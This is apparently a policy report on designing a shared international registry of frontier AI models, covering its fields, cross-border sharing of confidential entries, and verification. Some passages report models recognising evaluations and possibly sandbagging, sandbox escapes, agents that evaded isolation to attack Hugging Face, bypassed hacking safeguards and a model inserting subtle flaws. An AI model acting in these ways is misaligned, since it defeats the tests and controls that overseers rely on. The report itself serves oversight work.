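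The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that solves a problem 30 percent of the time will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 97 percent of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97), so one developer could report 30 percent and another 97 percent for models of equal ability. Small tests add more uncertainty. The model in the earlier example broke into 14 of 20 simulated hospital networks, a success rate of 70 percent, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48 to 85 percent.

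Each test result should come with the exact versions of the model and the test, the tools and software around the model, the number of tasks and attempts, the time or money allowed for each task, whether the safeguards were on, the date of the test, and who ran it. The developer's staff need nearly all of this information to run the test, so recording it should add little work.

The federation should agree on a few tests that every developer runs in the standard way, and each developer would also report its strongest results on dangerous abilities. Officials would have to replace the common tests often. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that frontier models scored under 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 test when it launched in March 2026. By November a model had reached the maximum score, so the test can no longer show whether a later model is better with an adapted setup.

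### Models that recognise tests

Good notes on test conditions are not enough if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

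That makes encouraging results hard to interpret. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside in 3.1 percent of test scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The newer model may well be much better behaved. But it also voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The two percentages alone do not show how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

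The simplest remedy is to record how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test. If a developer runs 1,000 scenarios and the model mentions this in 96 percent of them, only 40 remain in which it didn't. A model that misbehaves in 1 percent of such runs would show no misbehavior in any of the 40 about two-thirds of the time (0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67). An official who knows this will treat a clean result with caution.

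This measure misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it. A model that recognises a test may act better than it otherwise would on a test of behaviour, or deliberately do worse on a test of ability. A deliberately lowered score shows only the minimum that the model can do, so officials should give more weight to a high score on a dangerous ability than to a low one.

### Safeguards and the security of the weights

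A government that reads about a dangerous ability will want to know who can use it. The safeguards field should record which requests the developer blocks, who can use the model without the blocks, and whether testers got around them. Developers already have this information, but they describe it in very different ways, and a full answer can run to many pages. A shared form can probably hold only a summary of a few sentences.

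Safeguards also affect how officials should read the test results. A score with safeguards on suggests what an ordinary customer could do with the model, while a score with them off suggests what someone who stole the weights could do. The score without safeguards matters more if the developer's security is weak.

California and New York require large developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models, though developers can redact details that would endanger their cybersecurity. A level on a common scale would make companies easier to compare than a description would. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) proposes five levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against top-priority attacks by the most capable states. A developer could enter its level and name whoever assessed it. Officials would then know roughly which attackers could steal the model, and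 a leak of the level alone would help a thief less than a leaked description of the security measures.

### AI's part in building the next model

Developers increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and this may become the main reason abilities change quickly. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research, among the challenges that California still has to address. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Neither California's law nor New York's has an item for this use of AI in the transparency report.

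A single percentage, such as the share of code that AI wrote, would be easy to collect but nearly useless. One company might count every AI suggestion that a programmer accepts, and another only complete changes that AI made alone. Neither number would show whether people or AI chose the experiments. Officials would learn more by asking which registered models worked on the new one, how long those models did research without a human decision, and which steps still need a person's approval.

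The first of these would also let officials find every later model that a given model had worked on, if a developer discovered that it had been inserting a subtle flaw into the developer's code or training data. Officials could not rely on the parent field for this, because a model can help build another without being its starting point.

The last core field is a forecast of what the developer's next model will be able to do, and when. This also has precedents. The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of 2024, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, would have required companies to report the training activities they planned for the next six months. Signatories of the EU Code who define levels of risk by capability must estimate when they expect a model to exceed the highest level they have already reached. They include these estimates in their safety frameworks and must give the AI Office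 an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of confirming it, so the office should already have some forecasts.

Forecasts will often be wrong, and a developer may fear a penalty for a bad one. California's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, and a registry law should copy that exemption. Officials can still learn from the errors. In the hospital example, staff expected the model to break into three or four networks, and it broke into 14. If a company's forecasts are too low like that several times in a row, it doesn't understand how quickly its own models are improving.

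A forecast is among the most harmful fields to leak because it could move share prices and encourage rivals to speed up. Some governments may reasonably decide to keep it in the home country's registry and share only a warning that a large step is coming.

### Would a longer form mean less compliance?

The usual objection to a list like this is that every field adds work, and companies facing too much of it will file late, fill in fields carelessly or not register at all. The evidence partly supports this. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 4,209 trials whose results were due under American law and found that sponsors had reported only 41 percent on time. Results take more effort than any other part of a trial record, but weak enforcement probably mattered too, since the US government had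 not fined anyone for missing the deadline.

In the public-sector AI registers that Das and Guha compared, the average American record was only 55 percent complete but still held 11 or 12 answers, more than twice the five in a complete Argentine record. But records with scattered gaps are hard to combine. If each field is filled in 55 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 17 percent of records will have all three fields that an official wants to compare (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). For a federation, a short form that everyone completes is better than a long one with random gaps.

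That is a good argument against 35 fields, but not against 13. Developers already have the answers to most of the 13, and a shared form could reduce the total work. A company that files separate forms of this length in five countries has to prepare 65 answers under slightly different definitions, compared with 13 on a shared form. Governments can also start with the first five fields and add the rest once the exchange works. They could exempt small developers from the last four, as the American state laws exempt small developers from their heavier duties.

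Blank fields will be less of a problem if the form distinguishes "none", "unknown" and "withheld". When developers redact a document published under California's law, they must describe the kind of information they removed, justify the removal and keep the full text for five years. A registry could apply the same rule to withheld fields, so officials would at least know that an answer exists.

None of this helps if a company hides a model because it fears its forecast or its account of AI-led research will lead to a ban. Any promise not to punish developers for urgent notices would therefore have to cover registry entries too.

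### The core fields in order

In this ranking, need counts double, and a high leak score means a leak would do little harm. When totals are equal, the field with the higher need score ranks higher. The scores are judgments, and a reasonable official might change many of them by a point.

| Rank | Field | Need | Held | Comparable | Checkable | Leak | Total | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
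| 1 | Responsible legal entity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 | Public |
| 2 | Model and version code | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 | Public after release |
| 3 | Access status | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Public after release |
| 4 | Countries and outside operators | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | Confidential |
| 5 | Dates of training, first internal use and release | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 | Release date public, others confidential |
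| 6 | Capability results with conditions | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | Confidential |
| 7 | Codes of linked incidents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Confidential |
| 8 | Training compute by stage | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Confidential |
| 9 | Parent model | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | Confidential |
| 10 | AI's part in development | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | Confidential |
| 11 | Expected next capability level | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Confidential |
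| 12 | Safeguards | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Confidential |
| 13 | Security of the weights | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Confidential |

The top five fields would give governments a dependable list of models and the people to call about them. Governments could agree on these fields quickly because the definitions are simple. Capability results are more valuable than their sixth place suggests, but they will take longer to standardise, and a leak could do serious damage. Developers could still publish anything marked confidential, as many do with their test results.

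### A specimen entry

This entry describes the invented model from the hospital example, which its developer uses only in-house. It is the second version of a model that the developer had already registered.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible legal entity | Example Labs Ltd, Ireland |
| Model and version code | 7QX4M, version 2; internal name "build 1014"; no product name |
| Access status | Internal use, 900 staff; one outside testing firm |
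| Countries and outside operators | Trained in Norway; weights stored in Norway and Ireland; no outside operator |
| Dates | Training June 1 to July 10, 2026; first internal use July 27, 2026; no release planned |
| Capability results | Broke into 14 of 20 simulated hospital networks on September 14, 2026. Standard tools, one attempt and 12 hours per network, no human help, safeguards off. Developer's own test. Model mentioned a possible test in 11 of 20 runs. Version 1, same conditions: 1 of 20. |
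| Linked incidents | None |
| Training compute | From parent: 1.6 × 10²⁶. Added by reinforcement learning: 2.4 × 10²⁵. Synthetic data: unknown. |
| Parent model | 7QX4M, version 1 |
| AI's part in development | Version 1 wrote training code and ran experiments for up to two days without a human decision; staff approved every training run |
| Expected next capability level | Version 3 in March 2027; 60 percent chance of at least 18 of 20 networks under the same conditions |
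| Safeguards | Hacking requests blocked for all but 40 staff; outside testers bypassed the block twice, and the developer fixed both weaknesses |
| Security of the weights | RAND level 3, by the developer's own assessment |

The public would see only the company's name. An official in another country would see that a model with serious hacking ability exists, that 40 people can use it without restrictions, and that the developer's security might not stop a capable state from stealing it.

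Version 2 used only 15 percent more compute than version 1, so under the 20 percent rule for compute alone, the developer could have reported just the model's name. It must submit a complete filing only because McKernon and colleagues apply the same rule to dangerous abilities, and the number of hospital networks the model could break into rose from one to 14.

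## Sharing confidential entries between governments

Many governments would want to read an entry like the one for Example Labs, and so would thieves and rival companies. Before sharing an entry, governments have to find a legal basis for sending it, decide which fields are too sensitive, choose where to store the shared data, appoint someone to run the system and agree on who may ask what. The legal basis comes first because the law can rule out some technical designs.

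### What four laws allow

A legal gateway is a provision that lets one authority pass confidential information to another. Officials who share a company's filing without one may be breaking the law.

| Authority | What it may pass on | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission and EU member states | Confidential information held under the AI Act | Foreign regulators that have a confidentiality arrangement with them |
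| New York | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | "Other governmental entities" |
| California | Incident reports, and reports from employees who work on safety risks | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies" |
| Illinois | Incident reports | The same recipients as in California |

The EU has the clearest route to foreign governments. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries" where necessary, if an arrangement guarantees adequate confidentiality. DIGIT, New York's oversight office, would probably count as a regulatory authority. CAISI is less certain to qualify, because it tests models but doesn't regulate anyone. An international body such as the OECD is not an authority of any country. The EU might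 therefore be able to send an entry to one American state but not to the federal testers who know most about the models.

A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for failing to distinguish publication from confidential disclosure to regulators. The distinction is sound because a company can reasonably fear reverse engineering after publication, whereas a regulator is legally required to keep the company's secrets. But Article 78 does at least set separate terms for foreign regulators. The European Commission's *Recital 167* also presents confidentiality as a basis for trust between authorities, which is a reason to protect shared entries rather than withhold them all from other governments.

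New York's gateway covers fewer documents but more recipients. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not define "governmental entities", so the term could include another state, a federal agency or a foreign regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended law gives DIGIT's parent department broad rulemaking power, so the department could probably settle the question itself. A regulation that named foreign regulators would still invite a challenge from the federal government, which regards foreign relations as its own responsibility.

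A bigger weakness is that the Act exempts transmitted reports from New York's freedom of information law but cannot exempt them from the law of Texas or France. A recipient government would need its own exemption, or journalists there could request the report. The gateway also doesn't mention the registration statement, so if DIGIT added a list of models to that form, it would need to check whether it could share the list.

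In the text published by Counsel Stack, California's list of recipients includes no foreign government, and "state agencies" most naturally means California's own. The list also doesn't cover the internal-use summaries, the only regular reports California receives on how companies use their models in-house. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same gaps. But the same few companies will file nearly identical summaries in New York, so a foreign government needs only New York's cooperation to get them.

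Any government can collect published documents without using a gateway or asking for access. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to publish their risk summaries in machine-readable form and, from 2028, redacted audit reports.

### Sharing through a financial regulators' platform

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The article begins with the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI had turned off the agents' safeguards to test their hacking skills. They were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and then coordinated the attack. Companies in every state use Hugging Face, so a report on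 such an event would be useful far beyond the state that received it.

New York is a good place to try this because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services. The approach would avoid years of procurement and legislation, and other states' financial regulators would deal with a department they already know. But in some states the reports would reach the wrong offices. California and Illinois put their emergency management agencies in charge of AI incidents, and those agencies don't regulate banks. Someone in those states would have to give the agencies access or forward the reports to them.

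The exchange would also run mostly in one direction. New York could send its reports to California, but California's closed list doesn't clearly allow it to send its own in return. Two small amendments, one in California and one in Illinois, would fix this. Even without them, Narayan's proposal is probably the fastest way to test whether American officials can share AI reports securely, since it needs no new database and no new law in New York.

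### When a federal filing replaces a state one

California, New York and Illinois let a developer follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's own. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, the state designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least as strict, and the developer declares that it will follow the designated document. Any breach of the federal rule then also violates state law. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports. Illinois extends it to safety frameworks and audits, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits too.

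These equivalence clauses reduce paperwork, but they can leave a state with nothing to share. New York requires developers to send it a copy of each federal incident report when they file it. California and Illinois have no such requirement, so after a developer switches to the federal rule, those states may have to ask the federal government for reports they now receive directly. Legislators adopting equivalence clauses should follow New York's version.

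A separate bill, introduced in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026, would have gone further by accepting a foreign standard. A developer with a similar safety protocol could have complied by agreeing to follow the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. This would be mutual recognition between Illinois and the EU, though Illinois would need a copy of the Model Report to learn anything from it.

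Congress could remove the state gateways. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development and extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. A federal reporting law could offer AI developers similar protection and include a gateway to allied regulators from the start.

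### Sorting the fields

Once a gateway exists, officials have to decide who may see each confidential field. They could use four levels: public, open to every member, open to named officials on request, and not shared abroad. Every member could see the model code and the name of the registry that holds the entry. Named officials would be able to see capability results and safeguards on request, while most governments would not want to share the developer's forecasts abroad.

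Officials should also consider what the fields reveal together. A list of countries is fairly harmless on its own, and so is a security level. But a thief who learns that a company stores a model's weights in Norway, and that its security would not stop a capable state, has found a target. A group of fields is therefore at least as sensitive as its most sensitive member, and can be more sensitive. A request for several fields at once needs more scrutiny than a request for each separately.

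Some fields become less sensitive over time. For instance, a model's existence is no longer secret after its public release. Software could automatically move such fields to a lower sensitivity level, so officials would have fewer secrets to guard.

### One question, three architectures

Suppose three registries want to know how many models broke into at least 10 of 20 simulated hospital networks under standard conditions this quarter. Registry A lists four such models, Registry B lists three and Registry C lists two. One model is in all three registries and another is in both A and B, so the nine entries describe six models.

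With a central database, an official types in the question and gets the correct answer, six, along with the full entries. The official can then ask something nobody planned for, such as how many of the six had weak security. But anyone who breaks into the database also gets all the entries.

A hub with an index holds only each model's code, the registry that has its entry and the date of the last update. It has no test results, so it sends the question to the three registries, which return the codes of the models that passed. The hub then removes the duplicates. An intruder would learn how many models exist, including unreleased ones, and when their entries changed, but not what they can do. The hub should delete the returned codes after each count, or it will gradually build a list of the most dangerous models.

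The third design has no hub. An official sends the question to each registry and gets back counts of 4, 3 and 2. Without codes, the official knows only that the true number is between 4 (if every model on the shorter lists is also on the longest) and 9 (if no model appears twice).

The registries can solve this by scrambling the codes. They agree on a secret key and use it to turn each code into a string of characters that looks random. The same code always produces the same string, so the official can count six different strings without learning which models they stand for. The key is essential because a five-character code of letters and digits has only about 60 million possible values (36⁵). Without the key, a computer could scramble them all in seconds to see which ones match. The registries should use a new key for every question so that nobody can follow a model from one answer to the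 next.

| Design | Answer | What else it can compute | What a breach of the shared system exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central database | 6 | Anything in the stored fields | Every member's shared entries |
| Hub with an index | 6, after the registries reply | Which models exist and where their entries are | Codes, locations and update dates |
| Direct queries, numbers only | Between 4 and 9 | Totals for each registry | No shared store; only the answers |
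| Direct queries, scrambled codes | 6 | Exact counts for agreed questions | No shared store; scrambled codes in the answers |

Intruders can still attack the national registries in all of these designs, and every extra copy of an entry adds risk. If each registry has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a given year, independent of the others, a model with full entries in five countries has almost a 10 percent chance of a leak that year (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). A central database would add a sixth copy. If the members instead kept the full entry in one lead registry, and the other four held only the code and the lead registry's name, the chance of a leak would fall to 2 percent.

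Every answer should also include the number of models without a result. "Six models passed" means something different if 40 models took the test than if seven did.

An index with scrambled counts seems the best design for most purposes. It gives correct totals, and a leak would do limited damage. It also fits the EU's rules better than a central database does, because regulators send the entries directly to one another. However, one slow registry can delay an answer for everyone, so urgent warnings should go straight to all members without waiting for a query.

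### Who could host it

A hub needs an operator, and members would care a great deal about who that is.

| Possible host | What it does now | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Tracks AI incidents and develops reporting standards | Member | Not a member |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Brings together government bodies that test AI | Founding member | Not a founding member |
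| A UN body | Assesses published research and holds meetings on AI governance | Member of the UN | Member of the UN |
| A new agency | Does not exist | Would have to join | Would have to join |

The OECD has the most relevant experience. Tax authorities exchange data under its standard and encrypt the files so that only the recipient can open them, which means a host does not need to be able to read the files it passes on. The OECD's weakness as a host is that its members are mainly rich democracies, and China is unlikely to send its companies' secrets through an organisation it has not joined.

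Members of the international network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have the technical staff to interpret an entry, which few diplomats could do. But the network is not backed by a treaty, and many of its members are testing bodies without a regulator's powers. It dropped its former name in December 2025, and the loss of "safety" fits a wider change. CSIS observes that international meetings have moved from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, even as national rules on frontier models have become more alike. Governments may soon find it easier to agree on a form for entries than on which body should receive them.

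A UN body would have the widest membership. On November 23, 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly approved over American objections, but the panel summarises existing research and can't demand a company's files. Negotiating the power to demand them with nearly two hundred governments would almost certainly take more than a year.

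Belfield's "IAEA for AI" would have the strongest mandate. The agency would promote research and access to AI while monitoring whether countries follow agreed safeguards. It would grow out of the network of institutes in stages, beginning with joint evaluations and eventually adding trial inspections of data centres. A separate agreement would give countries a reason to join by letting only those with certified rules import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield argues that monitoring is feasible because only five to ten companies matter and because the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material.

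The chip incentive would work well for a country that wants data centres and has no chip industry. It would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose consent the scheme would need. Belfield also concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if progress stopped depending on huge training runs, and he expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

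The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a more modest start. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on November 9. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Someone still has to write the alert form and run the mailbox, which would be a sensible first job for the OECD. If the alerts worked, members could add an index later.

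### Who may ask what

The members also need rules for requests, since a government that can search everything may use the system to help its own companies. A workable agreement could allow:

- any member to ask questions from an agreed list and receive counts
- a named official to request one model's entry, with a written reason, if a company sells the model in that country or it has caused harm there
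- any member to ask a developer's home government to confirm or deny a public report within 24 hours

The condition about harm reflects an existing demand. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* expects many governments to want incident reports when a model causes serious harm within their borders.

The list of questions has to be fixed because answers that are harmless separately can together reveal confidential information. Suppose an official asks how many models passed the hacking test and gets six, then asks how many passed outside Ireland and gets five. If Ireland has only one frontier developer, the official now knows that this company has a dangerous model. A rule against releasing very small numbers would not prevent this, because neither six nor five is very small.

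A recipient should also need permission before passing an entry on. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced by Hannes Snellman, requires the originating authority's agreement before anyone discloses information that authorities exchanged in confidence. An AI agreement could apply the same rule to sharing with a country's own intelligence agencies, though other members would find violations hard to prove. A log of who opened each entry would at least narrow the search for the source of a leak.

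### Would the United States and China share anything?

The main argument for a minimum exchange is the risk of accidents. If an unreleased American model escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese company, as OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, officials in Beijing might think the US government was responsible. A prompt message could prevent retaliation. Both countries also have an interest in knowing when criminals have stolen a powerful model, since either could be the next victim.

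Rival governments have agreed to report incidents to each other before. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, the United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined a convention that requires states to notify others of nuclear accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The convention left reporting of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, so no state had to reveal military secrets. A similar AI convention could cover model escapes, model thefts and attacks on foreign networks, but exclude military models and all test results.

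The reasons for refusing are also strong. Sharing entries would reveal the size of the leading country's advantage and what the other country lacks. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese developers can buy, so a truthful Chinese entry on compute and training locations might expose a violation. Both governments see frontier models as military assets. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the US voluntary programme covers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. An intelligence agency is unlikely to share entries with Beijing.

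Even when a government reports an accident, such as an escaped model, it reveals that the model exists and that its developer lost control of it. If two governments exchanged such notices, neither could easily tell whether the other was reporting everything, so each might suspect that it was the only one being honest.

The arguments against sharing apply much more to model entries than to accident notices. The United States and China look very unlikely to exchange entries regularly in the next few years. A direct line for reporting accidents is plausible, because each side would have to share information only when withholding it would be more dangerous. But each would learn almost nothing from those reports about how many frontier models the other has.

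### What the others could see on their own

The United States and China accounted for about nine in ten of the notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count. A federation that included neither country would lack the home governments of most frontier developers. But the remaining countries can still see much more than a tenth of the models, because developers also offer models in their markets.

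The EU's notification duty applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and in principle it takes effect before release. Most of the leading American companies have agreed to send Model Reports to the AI Office. If the EU signed confidentiality arrangements with regulators in Canada, Japan, South Korea and Britain, it could share those documents under Article 78 where necessary. The participating governments could also test any open-weight Chinese model themselves and require reports on training runs in their data centres and incidents in their territory.

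The group would know almost nothing about models that American and Chinese companies use only in-house. For the American models, New York's gateway could provide some information without going through the federal government, since DIGIT could decide to send its quarterly summaries to a foreign regulator. Even if the summaries named no models, the regulator would learn what risks a company sees in its internal use. For Chinese models that developers neither export nor publish, the group would have only China's public list, which doesn't have to include in-house models.

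## Checking entries and finding unregistered models

Sharing entries helps only if the entries are true and the most important models are registered. Officials who suspect a false entry at least know which company to call and which figure to ask about. If a developer hasn't registered a model, officials have to start from other evidence, such as a shipment of chips or a message from an employee.

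### Checking the documents

The easiest check runs while the developer fills in the form. Software can reject an entry if the release date comes before the start of training, or if a model's total compute is lower than its parent's. Some existing registers lack such checks. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) found in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German directory of AI projects, accepts arbitrary text in its fields.

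Officials can then ask for the documents behind a figure, such as training logs, test records and cloud invoices. Inspections are also used in other industries, and McKernon and colleagues cite the US Select Agent programme, which inspects organisations that handle dangerous substances to confirm what they have disclosed. The EU AI Office's first requests for information went to more than thirty developers, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). The office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered about the summer's hacking incidents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

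California is in a weaker position. According to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, state law bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, how they manage them or whether they follow their own frameworks. A false compute figure may not fall under any of these categories. The state also has no dedicated regulator to look for false figures, as Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes.

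Officials can also compare what a developer has filed in different countries. If it declared 9 × 10²⁵ operations in one and 1.2 × 10²⁶ in another, there may be an innocent explanation, such as different rules on synthetic data, which separate fields for each stage of training would reveal. But a developer that files the same false figure everywhere will pass this check, and governments that accept a single filing under mutual recognition will have nothing to compare.

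A single registry is enough to compare entries over time. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments across twelve pairs of versions. In their own accounts of the revisions, developers failed to clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, or 30 percent if a vague mention counts. They left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70 percent against 52 percent). AI models did most of the coding and no second person coded independently, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the pattern. If a registry keeps old entries, software can list every change, whether or not the developer mentions it.

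### Repeating the developer's tests

A government institute can repeat a test if it doubts the result, but a small test can expose only a large falsehood. Suppose a developer reports that its model broke into 2 of 20 simulated hospital networks, and the institute gets 14 of 20 under the same conditions. Chance cannot plausibly explain that gap. If the institute gets 5 of 20, the case is much less clear, because a model with a true success rate of 10 percent would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time.

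The testers also need to know that they have the registered model. A developer could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights when it files the entry, and the testers could compute it again on the copy they test. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, so the developer couldn't substitute a weaker version without the testers noticing. Checking the fingerprint requires access to the weights or to the computer that holds them, which developers are reluctant to give. Testers who have only the public product cannot be sure which version they are testing.

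Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's new power to evaluate models covers unreleased ones. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). If one thorough evaluation takes six people two months, the unit could complete 36 a year only by doing nothing else. Kumar and Manning forecast that 77 models would be above the EU threshold at the end of 2026. Members of a federation could divide the models among their institutes, or hire independent evaluators, provided the government rather than the developer chooses and pays them.

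Repeating a test does not help if the model detects it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test, and researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road. For AI, the closest equivalent to a road test is a sample of the model's ordinary work, including its work inside the company that developed it.

### A compute check in round numbers

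Officials can check declared training compute by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the utilisation and the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice, is often between 30 and 50 percent in large training runs because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

Suppose a developer declares 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the American threshold. Purchase records and invoices suggest that it used 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, for about 10⁷ seconds, or 116 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is 25,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 10⁷ = 10²⁶. But the official is unsure about both the utilisation and the length of the run:

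| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Peak operations per second, each | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Seconds | 8 × 10⁶ | 10⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁷ |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 1.5 × 10²⁶ |

The declared figure is within the range, so the official can't show it is false, even though the middle estimate reaches the threshold. If the developer had declared 2 × 10²⁵, even the lowest estimate would be three times higher, and the official would have good reason to demand the training logs. The check can catch large understatements but can't settle a dispute near a threshold.

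DeepSeek published enough about DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 for anyone to try this on a real model. It reported 2.8 million chip-hours, or about 10¹⁰ chip-seconds. At full speed, the chips would have performed about 10²⁵ operations in that time. A second method uses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token (a fragment of text), so 37 billion parameters in use and 14.8 trillion tokens give 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The chips would then have run at 33 percent of their peak speed, which is normal.

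However, DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. An official who assumed 40 percent of the 8-bit peak would have estimated 8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than twice the result of the second method. All these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that its account is consistent. To verify the account, an official would need at least one of the numbers from somebody else, such as the chip seller or the electricity company.

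### How well existing registers are filled

An outside audit of Germany's two main AI directories by Peljto and colleagues suggests that registers work poorly when nobody enforces them. One directory, the federal administration's Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, listed 115 active systems in May 2026 and 205 more that were planned, in development or being phased out. Its fields for data protection impact assessments were empty for every system the team analysed. The other, Plattform Lernende Systeme, listed 1,305 projects but had no fields for risk assessments. Neither directory had an entry from the two federal police agencies, despite credible reports that German police use AI.

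These directories are voluntary and serve partly to promote AI projects, so they are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a legal duty. Still, Peljto and colleagues also cite Dutch research from 2024 in which more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5 percent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. The same research found that filling in the form made civil servants think about whether a system was justified and how they were managing its risks, a benefit that outsiders could not see.

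*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that frontier developers have become less open. It scores companies on 100 items of information about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the topics on which the 13 companies disclosed least. The two averages are not directly comparable, because only 9 of the 100 items stayed the same and the set of companies changed, but other details support the trend. Only 7 companies agreed to submit a report, down from 14 the year before, and AI21 Labs withheld a compute figure for its 2025 model after publishing one for its 2024 model. Officials therefore cannot expect to find much on company websites to check confidential entries against.

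Reviews of compliance with the new laws are only beginning. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's governance framework promises to give each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards contained no tiers. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It had assessed the models under a separate framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control.

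This review covers one company and comes from a critic, and a court might accept OpenAI's explanation. But anyone can repeat the review, because both the promise and the system cards are public. The EU's notifications and Model Reports are confidential, so only officials can check them this way.

### Looking for models nobody registered

To find a missing entry, officials need records that the developer does not control, or a person willing to talk. The main sources reveal different things:

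| Source | Who holds the data | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and export records | Chip makers, resellers, export authorities | Companies able to do a very large training run | What the chips are doing; smuggled chips |
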